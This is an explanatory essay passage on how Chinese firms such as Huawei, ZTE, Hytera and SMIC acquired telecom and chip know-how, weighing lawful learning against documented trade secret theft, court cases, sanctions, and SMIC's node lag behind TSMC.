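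Tan credits reverse engineering with a significant role. Foreign makers had each spent more than ten years and billions on developing a switch, while the Chinese firms needed only a few years and very little money. This gap suggests that reverse engineering helped, but Tan acknowledges that advances in technology had made the job easier and cheaper, and a team starting in 1988 could buy far better chips than one starting in the 1970s. Datang's failure does not rule out reverse engineering in general, because copying a specialised chip is much harder than studying what a whole switch does and finding another way to do it.

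Licensing contributed little to the Chinese makers' switches. Tan found that multinationals rarely licensed technology or sold production lines to independent Chinese telecom makers, because they were unwilling and the fees would have been enormous. The lawsuits that Huawei later faced over copying concerned products other than telephone switches.

Shanghai Bell and the imported switches probably helped most by providing working examples and training. The HJD-04's design seems to have drawn more on military computing. Mu and Lee are likely right that know-how spread from the joint venture, but it would have been of limited use to a team that didn't already understand computers.

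### Starting in the countryside

As with train brakes, buyers of switches wanted a service record that new makers lacked. New makers could more easily sell to rural exchanges, which were smaller, so a fault cut off fewer people, and whose operators had little money to spend on a famous name. The multinationals concentrated on the cities, where customers paid more for quality. They mostly left the countryside alone, so Chinese firms did not need a law to reserve that market for them.

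Li and Lazonick write that local operators made their own purchasing decisions until 1998. This also helped Chinese makers, which could sell to one county at a time, whereas a train factory had to satisfy a single ministry. ZTE's predecessor had 13% of the rural market by 1993. Huawei's switches were cheap, and it sent large numbers of engineers to remote exchanges to repair them, fix software bugs and adapt them to local conditions. This work gave Huawei the operating experience it lacked.

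Li, Capone and Malerba (2019), in *The long march to catch-up*, note that the government's five-year plan for 1996 to 2000 kept up rural demand by promising telephone access in every village. They also simulated China's later mobile industry, with weak domestic firms competing against strong foreign ones in a core market and a peripheral one. The domestic firms caught up only if the peripheral market was large enough. They designed the model to reproduce what had happened in mobile networks, so it is only indirect evidence about switches, but it suggests why a smaller country might struggle to repeat the strategy.

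### The state as customer and partner

By the mid-1990s the Chinese makers had working products and official help selling them. Tan lists procurement rules, limits on foreign investment and favourable financing among the measures that often protected the local market. In 1994 the Shenzhen government designated ZTE a high-tech enterprise, and the company received the top credit rating for bank loans.

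Huawei went further and set up joint ventures with its customers. At the time, provincial telephone authorities both bought switches and managed state-owned equipment factories. An authority could improve its factories' results by having them make Huawei's products, which gave it a reason to buy from Huawei. *Effective Strategies to Catch Up in the Era of Globalization* (Gao, 2011) reports that Huawei's revenue in Sichuan rose from about 40 million yuan in 1996 to 500 million in 1997, the first year of its venture there. Huawei's switches could not have improved that much in a year, so most of the increase must have come from the new relationship with the buyer.

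In Tan's figures, imports fell from 54% of the market in 1992 to 5% in 1997 and to zero by 2000. Over the same years, joint ventures rose from 36% to 63% and then slipped to 57%, while independent Chinese makers rose from 10% to 32% and then 43%. Smith-Gillespie reproduces a consultancy's figures for individual suppliers, which fit this pattern well. The table shows how many million lines five of them shipped, with Shanghai Bell's counted under Alcatel.

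| Supplier | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcatel | 8.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Huawei | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Great Dragon | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ZTE | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Datang | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The four Chinese firms' combined share of shipments nearly doubled in two years, from 21% to 41%.

### Why Shanghai Bell fell behind

For a time Shanghai Bell was a leader, at least by volume, and Li and Lazonick report that by 2000 it was the world's largest supplier of telephone switches. But it got there by making a Belgian design for Chinese customers. Its foreign parent already had laboratories elsewhere and had little reason to help a Chinese affiliate develop rival products or compete with it abroad.

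Car joint ventures had the same weakness. According to Li and Lazonick, Shanghai Volkswagen made 92% of its Santana locally by 2000, but when the Chinese partner pressed for a jointly developed model, Volkswagen did the work in Brazil and let only ten Chinese engineers take part.

Majority ownership did not solve this for the Chinese side. In October 2001 Alcatel raised its stake in Shanghai Bell from 31.65% to half plus one share, according to Gregson's *Alcatel's Chinese business merges in Alcatel Shanghai Bell* (2001). Part of the increase came from a Belgian government fund that held 8.35%, so Chinese owners had presumably held about 60% until then. Li and colleagues write that foreign partners took back control of their ventures to slow the transfer of skills to local companies. As late as 2012, China Daily described an Alcatel-Lucent executive as the driving force in turning the Shanghai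 venture from a manufacturing centre into a research hub.

### Great Dragon, Huawei and ZTE

Great Dragon had the most celebrated Chinese switch, the HJD-04, and excellent political connections, but by 2002 it had been broken up. Some of its troubles arose because the government wanted to share the HJD-04 widely. Many small factories began making the switch, none at an efficient scale, and they undercut each other until prices were unsustainable. Great Dragon brought together nine of these manufacturers. Former employees told Smith-Gillespie that its governance was very complicated and that it wasted resources.

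Gao writes that the company was also used to getting orders through the government and never developed good service. From 1998 some operators replaced its switches with ones from Huawei and ZTE. Its revenue peaked at 5 billion yuan in 1997 and then declined, even though it shipped over 60% more lines in 1998, which suggests that prices were collapsing.

Huawei's approach to service was very different. When part of Heilongjiang province's network failed in 2000, its engineers arrived within a day, traced the fault to another firm's equipment and stayed to help fix it. Huawei also kept developing new products, spending around a tenth of its revenue on research. Eastcom, a state-controlled equipment maker that relied on Motorola's technology, dissolved its research department in 1991. According to Gao, Eastcom's revenue in 1995 was 3.3 billion yuan, more than twice Huawei's. By 2009 it had reached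 only 3.8 billion, while Huawei's was 141 billion. Eastcom looks like an example of what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in its ability to absorb new knowledge in a fast-moving field may never catch up.

Gao's interviews took place between 2002 and 2010, when everyone knew which firms had succeeded, which makes it easy to credit their success to good management. The service failures are stronger evidence than general praise for Huawei's culture, because they led customers to replace equipment. Li and Feng (2022), in *China's Innovative Enterprises at the Frontiers*, emphasize managers' autonomy to choose investments and sustain them. That fits ZTE as well as Huawei. ZTE had state shareholders, as Great Dragon did, but its founder, Hou Weigui, had substantial control over its strategy, so state ownership alone can't explain why Great Dragon failed.

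## Mobile and data networks: Huawei, ZTE and Hytera

By 2000 Chinese operators trusted Huawei's and ZTE's telephone switches, but demand was moving to mobile networks and the internet. The two firms followed it into base stations and routers, where they met rivals who accused Huawei in particular of stealing. In November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Huawei is also the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment (Jeyaretnam 2026, *China’s Huawei Convicted in U.S. Over Bank Fraud, Iran Ties*). The evidence that theft explains a company's growth is thin for Huawei but much stronger for Hytera, a smaller Chinese maker of two-way radios.

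### Cisco's router code

Cisco, an American company, dominated the market for routers, the machines that direct data between computer networks. In January 2003 it sued Huawei in Texas, saying Huawei had copied Cisco's source code, its commands and parts of its manuals. In June the judge barred Huawei from using some of the disputed code. Cisco dropped the suit in July 2004, after Huawei had changed its software and manuals, so no court decided the whole case.

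There is little dispute that Huawei copied some of Cisco's code. At the 2026 trial, Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, acknowledged that lines of it had turned up in Huawei's software, according to Sisak and Neumeister's *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). He said Huawei had recalled the routers it sold in the United States and offered customers Cisco routers instead.

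Some of the code was for EIGRP, Cisco's then-proprietary method of finding the best path through a network. A company that already owned Cisco routers would want any new router to work with them, but Cisco had not published the details competitors needed to make theirs compatible. This doesn't excuse the copying, but it helps explain why it happened in routers, where the market leader controlled some of the protocols that machines used to communicate.

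### The intrusion at Nortel

Hackers broke into the computers of Nortel, a Canadian maker of optical and mobile network equipment, in 2000 or earlier. They used passwords stolen from seven executives, including the chief executive, to download technical papers, research reports and business plans. In 2004 Brian Shields, who led the internal investigation, traced the traffic to internet addresses in Shanghai. Nortel did little beyond changing the passwords. The company went bankrupt in 2009.

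Shields suspects that Huawei benefited, and Huawei denies it. The suspicion is reasonable, since Chinese state hackers did attack companies for commercial secrets. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* describes a series of such campaigns, including one for which the United States indicted five military officers in 2014. But an address in Shanghai doesn't show who received the files, nobody has published a Nortel design or Nortel code found in a Huawei product, and no court has tested the claim.

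The intrusion is also a poor explanation for Nortel's collapse. Nortel's revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to under $11 billion in 2002, when the telecom bubble burst, and an accounting scandal followed. Huawei's worldwide sales in 2002 were less than $3 billion, so it cannot have taken most of the business Nortel lost. Whether Huawei received Nortel's research remains the largest unknown in Huawei's history. If it did, the research could have saved it years of work.

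### T-Mobile's robot and the Brooklyn verdict

The American operator T-Mobile used a robot called Tappy to find faults in phones by repeatedly tapping their screens. Huawei supplied phones to T-Mobile, so its engineers had access to the robot's laboratory near Seattle. They photographed the robot, and in 2013 one of them took part of its arm away overnight to measure it. T-Mobile sued. In 2017 a civil jury found that Huawei had misappropriated trade secrets and broken its contract, but did not find the misappropriation wilful and malicious. It awarded T-Mobile $4.8 million, all for the breach of contract.

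US prosecutors then brought two criminal cases. One, in Washington state, concerns only T-Mobile. The judge moved that trial to October 2026, according to Law360's *Huawei Trade Secrets Trial Pushed Back To 2026*. The other, in Brooklyn, combined several alleged thefts with charges about Huawei's business in Iran. On 24 November 2026 the Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge prosecutors had used to portray Huawei as a criminal enterprise. Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is set for September 2027, according to Ganglani (2026) in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*.

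According to Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD*, jurors saw evidence that a Huawei engineer had used confidential information from Quintel, which had technology for improving phone reception, in a patent application while the two companies were discussing a joint venture. The trial also covered a 2004 episode in which a Huawei employee entered a closed trade show at night, took the cover off a rival's networking device and photographed the circuits. ITIF reports that his badge listed his employer as "Weihua".

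The Next Web (2026) remarked that the prosecutors' exhibits were router code and a phone-testing robot, "not a stolen breakthrough". Days before the trial, prosecutors dropped what may have been the most relevant allegation. It concerned an unnamed company that Fierce Network (2026), in an opinion article, identifies as almost certainly Motorola. Motorola had accused former employees of giving Huawei the design of a small mobile base station, which is much closer to Huawei's main business than a testing robot. The two companies settled in 2011.

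A conspiracy conviction requires only an agreement to steal and at least one step towards carrying it out, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the stolen information reached a product.

### Motorola against Hytera

We know that acquired know-how helped Hytera. The company makes two-way radios for police forces, emergency services and businesses, and its main competitor is Motorola Solutions. In the early 2000s both were moving from analogue radios to digital mobile radio (DMR), a technology Motorola had worked on since the late 1980s. The US appeals court opinion in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Hamilton, 2024) gives the history.

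In June 2007 Hytera's chief executive, Chen Qingzhou, approached G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, and eventually hired him with 600,000 shares, later worth about $2.5 million. Kok was surprised to find that Hytera had no working prototype after three years of work on digital radio. In an email that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quotes in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he wrote that Hytera needed an "injection of subject matter experts" to leapfrog Motorola.

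Two more Motorola engineers followed, Y.T. Kok and Sam Chia. For a time Y.T. Kok was secretly on Hytera's payroll while still working at Motorola. In June 2008 he downloaded more than a hundred documents to answer specific requests from Hytera about problems it had not solved. Together they took more than 10,000 technical documents and the source code for Motorola's radios. Hytera's engineers put segments of the code straight into their own products. The proof included small programming mistakes that appeared in the same places in both companies' code.

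After three years of its own work, Hytera had no prototype of a digital mobile radio (DMR). With Motorola's files and engineers, it had a product to sell in about two years, and in 2010 it became the second company to enter the DMR market, after Motorola. By 2014 it had launched a full line of radios that witnesses described as functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's.

Motorola's technology was unusually easy for Hytera to steal and use. Of the 21 trade secrets that Motorola presented at trial, 18 concerned software, which a company can copy exactly at no cost. Hytera already knew how to manufacture and sell radios, and its engineers had struggled with digital radio long enough to know which questions to ask. It also hired people who had worked with the code and could explain it, so, like the successful laboratories in Collins's laser study, it had both written information and help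 from people who understood it.

The district court put Hytera's savings in research costs at $73.6 million and its revenue from the radios at $734.1 million. Hytera's experts said the company could have released its radios in six months without the secrets, but the court did not find this credible. The time saved probably mattered more than the money. According to Motorola's expert, Hytera spent its savings on developing extra features and used its sales revenue to buy other companies, so the theft also helped pay for lawful growth.

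Motorola sued Hytera in 2017. In February 2020, after a trial of three and a half months, the jury deliberated for about two hours, found for Motorola on every claim and awarded it $764.6 million, which the judge later cut to $543.7 million. On appeal, Hytera no longer disputed that it had stolen the trade secrets and copied the code, and contested only the damages. In July 2024 the appeals court upheld $407.4 million for the trade secrets and sent the copyright damages back for a large reduction. The trade secret award alone exceeds the roughly $272 million in profits that the trial judge had attributed to the stolen material up to mid-2019, but Hytera had been selling the radios for nearly ten years before the verdict.

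The criminal case reached a narrower conclusion under a higher standard of proof. In January 2025 Hytera pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal at least one trade secret, and admitted that it had used some of the information in products it later sold (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *Chinese Telecommunications Company Pleads Guilty to Conspiring To Steal Technology*, 2025). The court fined it $50 million and sentenced it to five years' probation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology*, 2026). The judge found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits. G.S. Kok had pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to cooperate.

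After the verdict, Hytera tried to do without the stolen technology. It put 100 engineers to work on a new line of radios, the H-Series, and launched it 18 months later. The team started from an unreleased version of Hytera's existing code and removed the parts that two outside experts thought were Motorola's, rather than redesigning the radios "from the ground up", as Hytera claimed at the launch. Much of that code was Hytera's own by then, and even Motorola's expert agreed that it was "light years away from" the original, but one of Hytera's experts conceded that Motorola's secrets had influenced the starting point. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled that the H-Series was substantially the same product and ordered Hytera to pay about $70 million in royalties and interest.

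So Hytera became a real developer of digital radios, but it built them on stolen technology. Its engineers added to the design for a decade but were unable, or perhaps unwilling, to replace the technology it was based on.

### What Huawei bought, hired and paid for

Huawei gained much more know-how from lawful sources than from any misappropriation documented in court. The first lawful source was management consulting. In the late 1990s Huawei's engineers often designed what interested them, and projects ran late. From 1998 IBM consultants taught the company a method called integrated product development, in which staff from research, manufacturing, sales and service work on a product together. Managers review the product at fixed stages and cancel it if customers are unlikely to buy it. Ren Zhengfei told his staff to follow the method exactly before suggesting improvements. Other foreign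 consultants reorganised pay and accounting. Because IBM's consultants worked beside Huawei's staff for years, Huawei was also buying tacit knowledge.

Huawei also set up laboratories where the experts already lived. Around the turn of the century, it opened research centres in Bangalore, for software, and in Stockholm, Ericsson's home city. It opened others in Moscow, Texas and Silicon Valley. Ren credits a mathematician in Moscow with the algorithm that helped Huawei combine different generations of mobile technology in one base station, so that operators didn't have to run separate equipment for each.

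When Nortel collapsed in 2009, Huawei hired some of its engineers in Ottawa. One was Wen Tong, who had run Nortel's network technology research and later led Huawei's work on 5G. The engineers needed jobs and any rival could have hired them, though people who believe that Huawei killed Nortel sometimes cite the hires as evidence. Western firms bought most of what was left. Ericsson bought much of Nortel's mobile business, and in 2011 a group that included Apple, Microsoft and Ericsson paid $4.5 billion for its remaining patents.

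Hiring and consulting would have achieved little without Huawei's own research, which its annual reports record as follows.

| Year | Research and development (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13.3 | 8.9% |
| 2012 | 30.1 | 13.7% |
| 2015 | 59.6 | 15.1% |
| 2018 | 101.5 | 14.1% |
| 2021 | 142.7 | 22.4% |
| 2024 | 179.7 | 20.8% |

Huawei spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2018, compared with about $4.5 billion at Ericsson, although the comparison favors Huawei because its total also covered phones and chips. R&D's share of Huawei's revenue jumped after 2018 partly because revenue fell, but spending kept growing even then. Li and Feng emphasize this sustained investment, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Huawei relied on taking other people's results.

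### What an open standard publishes

Mobile networks suited a newcomer with many engineers because the industry publishes its technical specifications. A phone from any maker has to work with a base station from any other, so since 1998 companies have written the specifications together in a body called 3GPP, and anyone can download them. They describe how a base station arranges its signal in time and frequency, how it protects data against errors, which messages it exchanges with a phone, and which tests the equipment must pass.

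The standards archive includes companies' proposals, the simulations supporting them and the objections of rivals' engineers, as well as the final standard. In rail, foreign firms handed over drawings but withheld the reasons for the design. An engineer at Huawei could read many of the reasons behind a mobile standard for free and, several times a year, meet the people who had argued for them.

A standard still leaves much of the engineering to each manufacturer. It mostly specifies the signal that equipment must send, not how to recover a weak signal from noise, share capacity among thousands of moving phones, or build a low-power radio that survives ten winters on a mast. Hytera's radios used the same underlying protocols as Motorola's, but Hytera lacked Motorola's way of making them work, and stole it. Using a public standard also costs money, because companies hold patents on techniques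 that the standard requires and charge for licences. Heberlig said that Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licence fees over the years, 75% of it to American companies.

Huawei mainly implemented a 3G standard that European, Japanese and American firms had shaped, but by the time of 4G it was sending large teams to the standards meetings. China did not issue 3G licences until 2009, so Huawei had to find its first 3G customers abroad. One was Telfort, a small Dutch operator that needed base stations that could fit into cramped sites.

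Huawei helped shape the 5G standard. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Turkey, introduced polar codes, a new way of protecting data against errors, in a paper anyone could read. Huawei's researchers spent years making the idea practical, and in 2016 3GPP adopted polar codes for 5G's control signals. For the data itself, it chose a different method, which Qualcomm and others had supported. Huawei usually ranks first in counts of patents declared essential to 5G. But companies make these declarations themselves, and many would fail a careful check, so the counts are a better measure of effort than of quality.

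### Did theft make Huawei?

Theft could explain Huawei's rise only if the company stole know-how about the products that drove its growth, and did so before that growth began. Huawei would also have to have been unable to learn the same things nearly as quickly from standards, suppliers and new staff. Because mobile technology changes completely about every ten years, Huawei would then have needed either to keep stealing on a large scale or to have learned enough from the early thefts to keep up on its own.

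The proven and admitted cases of copying do not readily explain Huawei's rise in mobile networks. The copying of Cisco's code came early, but at that time Huawei earned most of its money from switches, transmission lines and mobile networks for telephone operators, not from the kind of router in Cisco's lawsuit. The T-Mobile case concerned a robot that tested phones, and by 2013 Huawei was already about as large as Ericsson. By the 5G generation, rivals had less technology worth stealing. In 2018 the chief architect of BT, the British operator, called Huawei the only true 5G supplier at that point.

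ZTE went from rural switches to 5G by much the same route as Huawei and became one of the world's largest equipment makers. Its best-known criminal conviction is for illegal exports, not copying. Cheap finance may also have mattered more than theft to both firms. The state-owned China Development Bank offered Huawei's customers a $10 billion credit line in 2004 and raised it to $30 billion in 2009. An operator in a poor country might well choose an adequate network it could buy on credit over an excellent one it had to pay for upfront.

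This argument has a gap, because successful theft may leave no record. If somebody found Nortel's designs in Huawei's optical or mobile equipment from the early 2000s, theft would look much more important. Without such evidence, the most likely explanation is that Huawei's people stole more than once, that this saved the company some time on particular products, and that Huawei would have become a leading equipment maker anyway. Heberlig was paid to tell the jury that "Huawei didn't steal its way to success", and his client was convicted of conspiring to steal, but he is probably right that theft didn't cause Huawei's success.

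### The sanctions of 2018 to 2020

Huawei and ZTE had reached parity in equipment but still bought many of the most important parts from abroad. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American technology to Iran illegally. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the staff responsible, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American processors, optical components and software, and within about three weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump intervened, and in July the department lifted the ban after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

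Huawei had prepared better, with large stocks of parts and chips of its own design. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. That hurt less than Washington expected, because Huawei could still have its chips made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. In May 2020 the department closed this route by requiring foreign factories to get an American licence before delivering chips that Huawei had designed, if they were made with American machines or software. Every advanced factory used such tools. A second rule in August extended the requirement to chips designed by others. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in September.

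Huawei's accounts show that its dependence on outside chip suppliers was worst in phones. Revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by half in 2021, from 483 to 243 billion yuan, partly because Huawei had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could keep getting components. Sales to network operators fell by only about 7%. Phone makers need huge numbers of the newest chips every year, while base stations sell in far smaller numbers and can use somewhat older chips, so stockpiles for them last longer.

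Ericsson and Nokia didn't make their own advanced chips either, and buying them is normal in the industry. The sanctions showed that the parity of Huawei's equipment depended on know-how that no Chinese company had and that a foreign government could withdraw. They didn't show that the equipment was worse than people had thought.

Huawei's total revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, but had recovered to 880.9 billion by 2025. It cannot sell to American operators, and Britain and Canada have also excluded it from their networks, but it does a large business in most other countries. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Ganglani that the verdict was unlikely to slow the company and would strengthen Beijing's resolve to support it. Huawei is still short of chips. In September 2026 its rotating chair, Eric Xu, said that it could not make enough AI chips and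 servers to meet demand in China, and so had no plan for a full expansion abroad.

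## Logic chips: SMIC and the engineers from TSMC

When TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020, Huawei turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, or SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC manufactures chips that other companies design, including logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. It learned much of how to do this from people who had worked at TSMC. By TSMC's count, SMIC hired more than 140 of them in its first few years. It later lost a jury trial over TSMC's trade secrets, and in 2017 it recruited a former TSMC research leader to develop its new processes. SMIC's best chips in 2026 are about as dense as those TSMC made in 2020, and TSMC has since moved to a 2 nm process.

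### How a factory makes a logic chip

A design company sends an electronic blueprint to the foundry (a contract chip factory), which turns it into a set of masks, the stencils for printing circuits with light. Machines coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film and print a pattern on it through a mask. The pattern guides the next step, which may etch material away, deposit a thin film, or implant charged atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The factory then polishes the surface flat and starts on the next layer. It builds the transistors first, then layers of metal wiring above them, and finally tests the chips and cuts up the wafer. TSMC's *Complaint* (2003) against SMIC puts the total at thousands of steps, and newer generations of chips need more than those of 2003 did.

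If a process has 1,000 steps and each one leaves 99.9% of the chips undamaged, only about 37% of the chips will survive them all (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If each step leaves 99.99% undamaged, the yield rises to about 90%, which is typical of a good established process.

The steps also affect one another. If a film is slightly too thick, the etching machine may stop before cutting through it, leaving a wire unconnected. Lengthening the etch to fix this may damage the layer below. A recipe that works in one factory can therefore fail in another with slightly different machines.

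Engineers learn to raise yield mostly by processing wafers. They test the finished chips, cut open the failures to find the cause, change a setting and try again. An advanced wafer can take two or three months to pass through the factory, so learning is slow. Engineers at a factory with large orders learn faster, because they have more failures to study and can try more changes at once.

### Projects 908 and 909

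China first tried to enter the chip industry by buying equipment. By 1985 its state-owned factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, but only one factory met its targets, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019). An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips that were 10 to 15 years out of date, with yields as low as 20 to 40%.

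In the 1990s the government concentrated its money on a few firms with foreign partners. Under Project 908 it gave Huajing 2 billion yuan and negotiated a joint venture with Lucent, an American firm, to transfer technology. The project took eight years from idea to production. By then, Huajing's equipment and processes were old and its chips were well behind the leaders'.

Project 909 avoided that delay and began making memory chips on time. Huahong, the Chinese partner, let Japan's NEC copy the layout of an existing NEC plant and staff the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. VerWey notes that this arrangement limited how much know-how spread to Chinese firms. It also left Huahong with few people who could develop the factory's next process. When the memory market slumped, the venture lost 700 million yuan in a year.

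### Hiring from TSMC

Richard Chang, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked at Texas Instruments and then run a foundry in Taiwan, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000. He built the company by recruiting heavily among ethnic Chinese engineers in Taiwan, the United States and Singapore, and the state helped with tax holidays and bank loans. SMIC was producing in volume by 2002.

Many of SMIC's recruits came from TSMC. One TSMC manager alleged SMIC had offered employees 50,000 shares and 50,000 options, and more to senior staff, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chip rivals step up their court battle*. TSMC said SMIC also expected the recruits to bring documents.

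TSMC sued SMIC in California in December 2003. Its evidence included an email, seized by prosecutors in Taiwan, in which an SMIC officer asked a TSMC employee for six process flows, the step-by-step recipes for making chips. The officer apologised for the long list and explained that "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation". In a later filing, TSMC cited a former SMIC engineer's estimate that 90% of SMIC's process for 0.18-micron (180 nm) logic chips was copied. TSMC also bought an SMIC-made chip on the open market and found it strikingly similar to its own chips and much less like those of Chartered, the only company reported to have licensed a 0.18-micron logic process to SMIC. SMIC called the filings a "courtroom smear campaign".

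The companies settled in January 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, as LawFuel (2005) reported, and each company licensed the other's patents until the end of 2010. According to the terms published by Design & Reuse, TSMC promised not to sue over the specific acts it had alleged, but did not license its trade secrets to SMIC.

In August 2006 TSMC sued again, accusing SMIC of breaking the settlement and using TSMC's secrets in newer processes, at 0.13 micron (130 nm) and below. SMIC denied it and filed its own claims, accusing TSMC of trying to discredit a competitor. In 2007 the judge found a "significant probability" that TSMC could prove SMIC was still using information it should have returned. According to TSMC (2007), the judge stopped short of a full injunction, partly because one granted in error could have severely harmed the much smaller SMIC. After a two-month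 trial in 2009, the jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*.

Five days after the verdict, the companies settled again. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC about 8% of its shares, plus the right to buy more (SMIC, 2009). It had already paid $135 million under the earlier settlement, according to TSMC (2009), bringing the cash total to $335 million. SMIC also accepted a judgment in TSMC's favour. In return, it could keep using the disputed technology if it kept it confidential. This arrangement was close to a licence, but it was expensive and TSMC did not willingly teach SMIC the technology.

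The stolen know-how probably saved SMIC time when it most needed it, as a new company with no process of its own. By 2009 SMIC was offering processes down to 45 nm, a year or so after TSMC had reached 40 nm. But offering a process is much easier than selling chips made with it in large numbers, and SMIC fell further behind at the next node. TSMC began volume production at 28 nm in 2011. SMIC followed with a basic version in 2015, and it didn't report until 2018 that an improved version, HKC+, was in mass production with industry-standard yields.

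### The arrival of Liang Mong-Song

Liang Mong-Song spent 17 years at TSMC before joining Samsung in 2011. According to Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he helped Samsung jump from 28 nm straight to 14 nm and win orders for an iPhone processor. TSMC sued, and a court barred him from working for Samsung until 2016. In 2017 SMIC's main shareholders invited him to strengthen its research, and he became its co-chief executive.

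Zafar writes that Liang brought 200 engineers from Samsung, but gives no source. Even if the number is right, they would have been only about a tenth of the research staff. Liang wrote that he led more than 2,000 engineers, and Caixin's *Key researcher leaves Chinese mainland's leading chipmaker* (2021) reported about 2,300. Liang was also part of a larger movement of engineers to China. Tiffert, in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, cites a 2019 estimate that more than 3,000 had moved there from Taiwan for two or three times their salaries at home. That was nearly a tenth of Taiwan's semiconductor research workforce.

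In December 2020 SMIC's board appointed Chiang Shang-yi, Liang's former boss at TSMC, to a post above Liang without consulting him. Liang told the board he would resign, but SMIC persuaded him to stay. In his letter, he wrote that in about three years he had completed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, which would take an average company more than ten years. He was defending his record and exaggerated a little, counting a process called N+1 as already in mass production. SMIC put its second generation of advanced processes only at "risk production", the trial stage before volume production, but it had clearly moved quickly.

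### From 14 nm to 7 nm without EUV

At 14 nm SMIC had to make a new kind of transistor, the FinFET. In older chips, current flows through a flat strip of silicon under the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. As engineers shrink the strip, the gate loses control and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. In a FinFET, the silicon stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it, which restores control. The fins should be tall, narrow and nearly vertical, which makes them fragile and hard to etch evenly across a wafer.

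Liang had already been through this change at Samsung, so he would have known which approaches had failed there, something SMIC could not learn by studying a finished chip. Before Liang arrived, SMIC had already set up a joint company in 2015 with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec to develop a 14 nm process. Two years after he arrived, SMIC reported that 14 nm was in mass production, although it brought in only 1% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2019.

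The difficulty at 7 nm was printing lines close enough together. A single exposure with immersion DUV can print lines that repeat about every 80 nm, but a 7 nm-class chip needs some lines twice as close. SMIC could not buy the EUV machines that print finer lines, because the Dutch government did not allow ASML to ship them to China. Instead, it prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one. Repeating these steps gives four. SMIC's newest process uses this method to turn a pattern that repeats every 128 nm into fins about 32 nm apart. Further exposures then cut the walls where the circuit needs gaps, and each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the others.

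SMIC made 7 nm chips without EUV lithography, which TSMC had shown was possible with its first 7 nm process in 2018. In 2022 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found 7 nm features in a bitcoin-mining processor made by SMIC. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt expected output to be very limited. But in 2023 Huawei put a 7 nm processor from SMIC into a phone that it sold in large numbers.

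SMIC made that processor with a process called N+2. Measurements from a laboratory run by the research firm SemiAnalysis make it unlikely that N+2 is an exact copy of TSMC's 7 nm process, though Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that it has a reputation as a close one. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives figures that imply N+2's gates were about 63 nm apart. The gates in TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, are 57 nm apart. The two companies also arranged the wiring above the transistors differently. Liang could not have taken the 7 nm process with him, because he left TSMC about a decade before it went into production. Later recruits might have brought parts of it, but no court has examined whether they did.

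### How far behind SMIC is

The table shows when each company began volume production. TSMC's dates come mostly from TSMC and, for older nodes, from SemiWiki's *TSMC Logic Technology Wiki*.

| Node | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 6 nm | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | not yet | 6 years so far |
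| 3 nm | 2022 | not yet | 4 years so far |
| 2 nm | 2025 | not yet | 1 year so far |

Some of SMIC's dates are debatable. Counting 7 nm from the bitcoin chip instead of Huawei's phone would cut that lag to four years or less. The 6 nm row pairs SMIC's newest process, N+3, with TSMC's N6, which it roughly matches in density but trails in some other respects.

For a decade, SMIC has stayed four or five years behind TSMC at each node it has reached, partly by skipping 20 nm and 10 nm, both of which TSMC produced. But the gap has grown when measured in generations. When SMIC began making 14 nm chips in 2019, TSMC's best process was 7 nm, two generations ahead. When Huawei launched the first phone with an N+3 chip in late 2025, TSMC was starting production at 2 nm, three generations beyond N6.

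### N+3 in 2026

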